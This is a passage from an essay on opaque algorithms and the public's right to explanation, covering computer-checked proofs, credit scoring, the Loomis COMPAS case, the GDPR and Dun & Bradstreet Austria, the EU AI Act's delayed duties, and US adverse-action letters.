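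But Sernau's team also released an edition meant for people to read. It has a clearer structure, plenty of documentation and about 300,000 lines of code, four times as many as the compact edition. So the shortest version is not the easiest to read, even in the team's own view. Letovsky allows that there may be other criteria besides size. Programmers know that cramming several operations into one line shortens a program but makes it harder for the next person to work on.

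### Unreadable proofs and unreadable predictions

Relying on an unreadable proof is much safer than relying on a prediction from an unreadable model. The pneumonia models correctly predicted that asthmatics rarely died, but this held only while hospitals kept sending them to intensive care, a condition that appeared nowhere in the models. A theorem has to state all its conditions, so an unreadable proof avoids one danger of intellectual debt, which is that nobody can tell when an unexplained answer will stop working. For example, mathematicians have proved many results on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis is true. If a computer-checked proof of the hypothesis were found, they could drop the assumption without knowing why the hypothesis holds.

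The two are also opaque in different ways. A single weight in a network usually has no meaning that anyone can state, but someone who knows Lean and the relevant mathematics can read any line of Alpöge's proof and say what it does. Number theorists cannot follow the whole proof because it is so long and draws on so many fields.

People can also replace a proof without losing the result, since a short proof unrelated to Alpöge's would establish exactly the same theorem. But a readable model that replaces a network will usually make somewhat different predictions, so a hospital has to ask how much accuracy it would lose.

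The loss to knowledge is similar, though. A mathematician who wants to solve a related problem needs to know how the hard estimate works, and can't learn that just from knowing that the hypothesis is true. A biologist has the same problem with a network that predicts a disease but reveals nothing about the disease's mechanism.

### Who will do the explaining

If explanation is to come later, there must be people who can produce it, or at least read what an AI produces and notice when it makes no sense. According to De Toffoli and Duede, the idea that mathematics may no longer need people especially worries aspiring mathematicians.

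Many mathematicians still want to understand the new results. According to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about the proof.

But rapid progress has driven people away from a field before, without any AI. In the same 1994 essay, Thurston recalled proving many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, without adequately explaining the ideas behind them. Within a few years, mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the field because they thought he was solving all its open problems, though he believed many interesting questions remained. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces, he did more to help others learn his way of thinking, which left him less time to prove theorems, and that field thrived.

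## Laws and arguments about the public's right to an explanation

Mathematicians who can't follow a proof can at least run a checker on it. Borrowers with low credit scores and defendants whom a program rates as dangerous usually can't check the result, though it may determine whether they get a loan or go to prison.

In *The Black Box Society*, the law professor Frank Pasquale (2015) compares this situation to a one-way mirror. Companies know a great deal about people, who know almost nothing about how companies use that knowledge. A bad credit score can cost a borrower hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a firm may score a worker as "high cost" without telling her. Pasquale asks whether a credit card company should be able to raise a couple's interest rate because they sought marriage counselling, and whether the couple should know if it does. The public can hardly debate the first question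 if companies keep the practice secret.

Pasquale thinks this weakens democracy as well as fair dealing. American regulators boasted of fining Google a record $22.5 million, about four hours of its revenue. Politicians faced no consequences for such small penalties because, as he puts it, "People can't be outraged at what they can't understand."

Pasquale defines opacity as "remediable incomprehensibility", which companies create by hiding information, by using the law to keep it secret, or by burying it, as a firm might do by answering a request with 30 million pages. This definition suits a secret points table better than a large neural network, which nobody may be able to make comprehensible. But Pasquale doesn't think disclosure is enough. If companies respond to it by adding complexity that brings no substantial gain in efficiency, he wants regulators to limit that complexity. This test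 would still permit an opaque model that was clearly more accurate.

Pasquale also discusses professional knowledge, citing Amar Bhidé's argument that a loan officer in Phoenix is more likely than a manager hundreds of miles away to spot a dubious local applicant. National scoring standards leave less room for what the local officer knows.

### Why people need reasons

Credit scores are the standard example. FICO has published only part of its scoring method, as Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) explains in a summary of work by Pasquale and Danielle Citron. Borrowers therefore don't know exactly which facts about them affect their scores. Hurley and Adebayo, in *Credit Scoring in the Era of Big Data*, add that people can do little to contest a score that is wrong or unfair.

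Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan because of an unpaid bill. If the bill belongs to someone else with the same name, she can contest the decision. If it's hers, she can pay it and apply again. She can't do either unless the bank tells her about the bill. She might also think one small unpaid bill shouldn't count against anybody, but to argue that publicly she would need to know the bank's rule as well as the reason for her own refusal.

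### A secret score in a Wisconsin court

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, the program that in Florida performed about as well as a short list of rules. The scores rated him a high risk for reoffending on all three scales. The judge mentioned them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when ruling out probation.

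Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he couldn't check the COMPAS scores because the company, Northpointe, kept its method secret. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), he lost 7–0 in 2016, even though the man who developed COMPAS said he hadn't designed it for sentencing.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court points out that Loomis could see his COMPAS scores and check a list of 21 questions and answers about his past. One answer gave him 12 previous arrests. If the true number had been 11, he could have corrected it, but he couldn't have found out whether the correction changed his score. He and the state even disagreed about how COMPAS used his sex. Loomis believed that being a man counted against him, while the state believed that the program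 scored men and women the same way and then compared him with other men.

The court did bar judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required them to give other reasons that support the sentence. Each report must also warn the judge that the method is secret, that no one has yet validated it on people in Wisconsin, and that some studies suggest it may rate too many minority offenders as high-risk. A judge who reads these warnings has reason to be careful, but still can't work out how far a particular score is likely to be wrong.

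The court also relied on the sentencing judge's statement that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. If so, the secrecy did not harm Loomis, though the scores were also of no use in sentencing him. Secrecy matters most when a score decides a close case, and the court left defendants in such cases with little more than the judge's account of what influenced the sentence.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but called the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and received few answers. The court had also refused a brief from Northpointe, over her dissent. Publishing the formula would probably have answered most of the justices' questions.

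### The European right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Companies may make them if a contract requires it, if the law authorises it, or if the person consents. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

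Lawyers argued for years over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because the regulation mentions explaining individual decisions only in its preamble. They also disagreed about what counts as a decision by a computer alone. A credit agency could say that it only calculates a score and that the lender decides. In 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, largely rejected that argument. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, it held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

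The leading case on explanations began when an Austrian phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached that result, it claimed trade secrecy.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) holds that people in CK's position have a genuine right to an explanation. The company must explain concisely and intelligibly "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, even if they are complex. It can't just hand over a formula or describe every step of the calculation, because neither would help an ordinary person understand why she was turned down and challenge the decision.

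The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. Suppose a lender requires 60 points, and an applicant has 55. Each year in the same job is worth 2 points, and living in a certain district is worth 15. The lender could truthfully tell her that three more years in her job would have got her the loan, or that moving to that district would have. The first answer gives her a goal, but only the second reveals the district rule, which she might want to challenge. A lender that would rather not defend that rule can leave out the second answer. That probably wouldn't satisfy the Court, which requires an account of the principles actually applied, but the applicant would have trouble noticing the omission.

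A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must now give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. This requirement rules out an Austrian provision that generally denied people access if it would compromise a trade secret.

The Court of Justice's approach sensibly gives CK an explanation she can understand and lets an official examine the formula. But she may have to take the explanation on trust, because only the official can compare it with the actual calculation. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted CK to receive the formula, the value assigned to each fact about her, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check the company's account. The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's proposal.

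### What people receive when they ask

CK's own experience suggests that they shouldn't trust it too readily. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that showed very good credit. That was unlikely to be the assessment that had lost her a €10 contract. An Austrian court ruled in her favour in October 2019, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling, saying that the company had told her enough. More than five years after the ruling, she was still waiting for it to be enforced.

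*Explaining automated decision-making* (Dexe and colleagues, 2022) gives a broader picture of what companies usually do than one disputed case can. Volunteers asked 26 insurers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden how they set their premiums, and the answers had various shortcomings and omissions. The study also found that different translations of the GDPR could lead companies to different views of what they had to explain. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court later compared several language versions and decided that the information must be useful and relevant as well as intelligible. The insurers answered before that judgment, so companies may now give better answers.

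### The AI Act and its delays

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that assess credit. Article 86, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, entitles people to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision that seriously affects them, and of the main elements of that decision. It covers cases where a person makes the final decision but relies on a machine, which the GDPR can miss.

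In July 2026 the EU postponed many of these duties. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the main dates. For systems used in areas such as credit, employment and justice, they work out as follows:

| Duty | Who receives the information | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Explain decisions made by a computer alone (GDPR) | The person affected | 2018 |
| Make the system clear enough for its users to interpret (AI Act, Article 13) | The organisation using it | 2 December 2027 |
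| Tell people that a high-risk system is involved (Article 26) | The person affected | 2 December 2027 |
| Explain the system's role in a decision (Article 86) | The person affected | 2 August 2026, on paper |

The law firm Steptoe (2026) notes that duties the amendments don't mention keep their original dates, and Article 86 appears to be one of them. But the amended text on EUR-Lex exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the December 2027 date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Every credit score in use today is a high-risk system already on the market. Together, these provisions seem to leave Article 86 with almost nothing to apply to for another year.

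The exemption could last much longer for a private lender that installs a system before the deadline and then doesn't change its design. Public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case. Before the amendments passed, critics quoted by Tech Policy Press warned that a delay would weaken the law because it doesn't apply retroactively.

### American letters of refusal

In the United States, lenders have had to give people reasons for much longer. A 1976 amendment to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to the specific reasons why a lender turned them down. Under Regulation B, which sets out the details, a lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that they must give specific reasons even if their algorithm is too complex for them to understand. That duty comes from the regulation, so it doesn't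 depend on the Bureau's guidance.

The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways to find the main reasons when a lender uses a points score. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each item with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. These invented figures show how the choice can matter:

| Item | Applicant | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants |
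|---|---|---|---|
| Time in current job | 10 | 30 | 32 |
| Existing debt | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Recent credit applications | 20 | 28 | 30 |

The applicant's largest shortfall is in job tenure (20 points) when she is compared with people who just passed, but in debt (30 points) when she is compared with everyone. A lender that reported only the largest shortfall would give her different advice depending on the method, even though the score is fully readable and both methods are acceptable. Lenders can reduce this problem by reporting several reasons.

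A lender that uses a neural network first has to estimate how much each fact contributed to the decision, perhaps with SHAP. Its letter to the applicant then depends on a post-hoc explanation, which can misrepresent how the model reached the decision.

The letters can also be terse. Under the commentary, a lender may write "length of residence" without saying whether it was too short. Lenders must also give the true reason, such as "age of automobile", even when the applicant may not see how it relates to repaying a loan.

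### Seeing without understanding

That last example is close to the main complaint of Selbst and Barocas in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018). They distinguish a model that people can't follow from one that they can follow but whose rules make no sense to them. A bank might publish the rule that people who apply for loans after midnight pay a higher rate. Everyone could understand the rule and still not know why it works or whether it's fair, and requiring models to be readable wouldn't tell them.

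Selbst and Barocas want organisations to document how they built a model, including what they chose to predict and why. Such a record would have shown that an American algorithm for selecting patients for extra care predicted the cost of their care instead of how ill they were.

Rejecting every rule that makes no intuitive sense would be a mistake, though. Ophthalmologists learned something new about the retina because researchers pursued an odd result. Curiosity is a good response to such results in a laboratory, but a bank should have to justify an odd correlation before using it to charge people more.

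Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without Knowing*, criticise the ideal of transparency more broadly. People can see inside a system without understanding it, and a disclosure can become outdated when the system changes. Disclosure can also shift the work of supervision onto individuals who lack the time and power to act on what they learn. They suggest looking beyond the code to the people and institutions around it.

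These objections show that disclosure isn't enough, which Pasquale had already accepted, but they don't show that it's useless. In 2016 ProPublica, a news organisation, compared COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, with public records of later arrests. It found that the program was much more likely to wrongly rate Black defendants as high-risk than white defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis. ProPublica started this public argument without the secret formula, but it did need the scores and the arrest records.

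### Do people hold machines to a double standard?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics demand more from machines than from people. People expect judges to give reasons in ordinary terms, not to describe the brain activity behind their decisions. Psychologists also have good evidence that people often can't report what influenced them. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of machines' decisions should be of the same practical kind as the reasons judges give.

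Ludwig and Mullainathan's mugshot study found that defendants' grooming helped predict judges' decisions, though presumably few judges would give it as a reason. If judges' explanations can leave out something like that, it's hard to justify rejecting a model merely because its explanation is incomplete.

But Frederick Schauer argued in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that people who give a reason for a decision also commit themselves to applying it in similar cases. If a judge gives one defendant probation because he has a steady job, the next defendant with a steady job can hold the judge to that reason. A letter explaining a neural network's decision creates no such commitment, because the network will score the next applicant by its weights, whatever the letter said. A written points table scores the next applicant by the same rules used to explain the last one's score.

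Scale also matters, because a harsh judge affects only the defendants in one courtroom, while an error in a score used across a whole state affects everyone in the same way. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) defend a double standard, arguing that it can be right to ask for more detail about how an algorithm works than about how a person decides. This seems reasonable where engineers can provide that detail, as they could with COMPAS, but it's a weak reason to prefer an unexamined human decision to a well-tested machine.

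### Publication or inspection

If a company publishes its scoring method, journalists, academics and rivals can examine it without waiting for an official to investigate. The usual objection is that people will game a published score. How much this matters depends on what the score uses. Someone who games a credit score by paying off debts becomes a safer borrower. But if borrowers learn that applications after midnight cost more, they can apply at noon without becoming any more likely to repay. Secrecy is therefore most useful for scores based on patterns nobody can explain, and those scores also most need outside scrutiny.

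Unlike the public, inspectors can run a model on thousands of real cases without exposing anyone's records, and can test a network that would be unreadable even if its owner published it. *The Scored Society* (Citron and Pasquale, 2014) argues that regulators should test scoring systems for fairness and accuracy, and that individuals should be able to challenge harmful mistakes. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act are a step towards this. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises certain systems directly, can now order companies to give it access to those systems and explain them, and can appoint outside auditors.

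But inspectors usually have to keep what they learn confidential. The GDPR binds regulators to professional secrecy, and the AI Office may use what it collects only to enforce the Act. The Office must publish its main enforcement decisions while protecting confidential information. Inspection may therefore stop a bad score without teaching the public much about how scoring works. The academics in Zittrain's escrow proposal could spread more of that knowledge if the terms of the deposit let them publish their findings.

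Inspection looks more valuable than publication for a large network, because so few people could use the weights. There is much less reason to accept inspection in place of publication when the model is a points table like COMPAS.

### Individual redress and shared knowledge

Most of these duties give one person information about one decision. That can help correct a mistake, which is reason enough to have them. But if a million people each receive a private letter, the public may still not know what lenders reward. A US Senate report on the 1976 amendments predicted that the letters would also have a valuable educational benefit, because rejected applicants would learn where their credit was weak.

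Some of the knowledge does become public. Court judgments are published, so anyone can read how little explanation CK received. American law also requires most larger mortgage lenders to report why they refused each application, and regulators publish the data without names. Researchers can compare how often lenders give each reason to different groups, although a category such as "credit history" doesn't show which part of the history counted.

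Citron, in *Technological Due Process*, explains why letters to individuals aren't enough. American administrative law has one procedure for deciding a person's case, with notice and a hearing, and another for making general rules, in which the public can take part. Both depend on clearly stated reasons. Automated systems blur the two. A programmer who decides how heavily to weigh past arrests is in effect making a rule for every defendant, but people outside the company might not hear about it until it affects someone's case.

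The public would have to learn the rule when an organisation adopts the model. The AI Act's register of high-risk systems comes closest to this. Companies will have to describe the data each system uses and the logic it follows, and most of the register will be open to everyone. But the Act requires only a "basic and concise" description, so a lender could probably comply without revealing enough for anyone to dispute how it weighs a person's debts or address.
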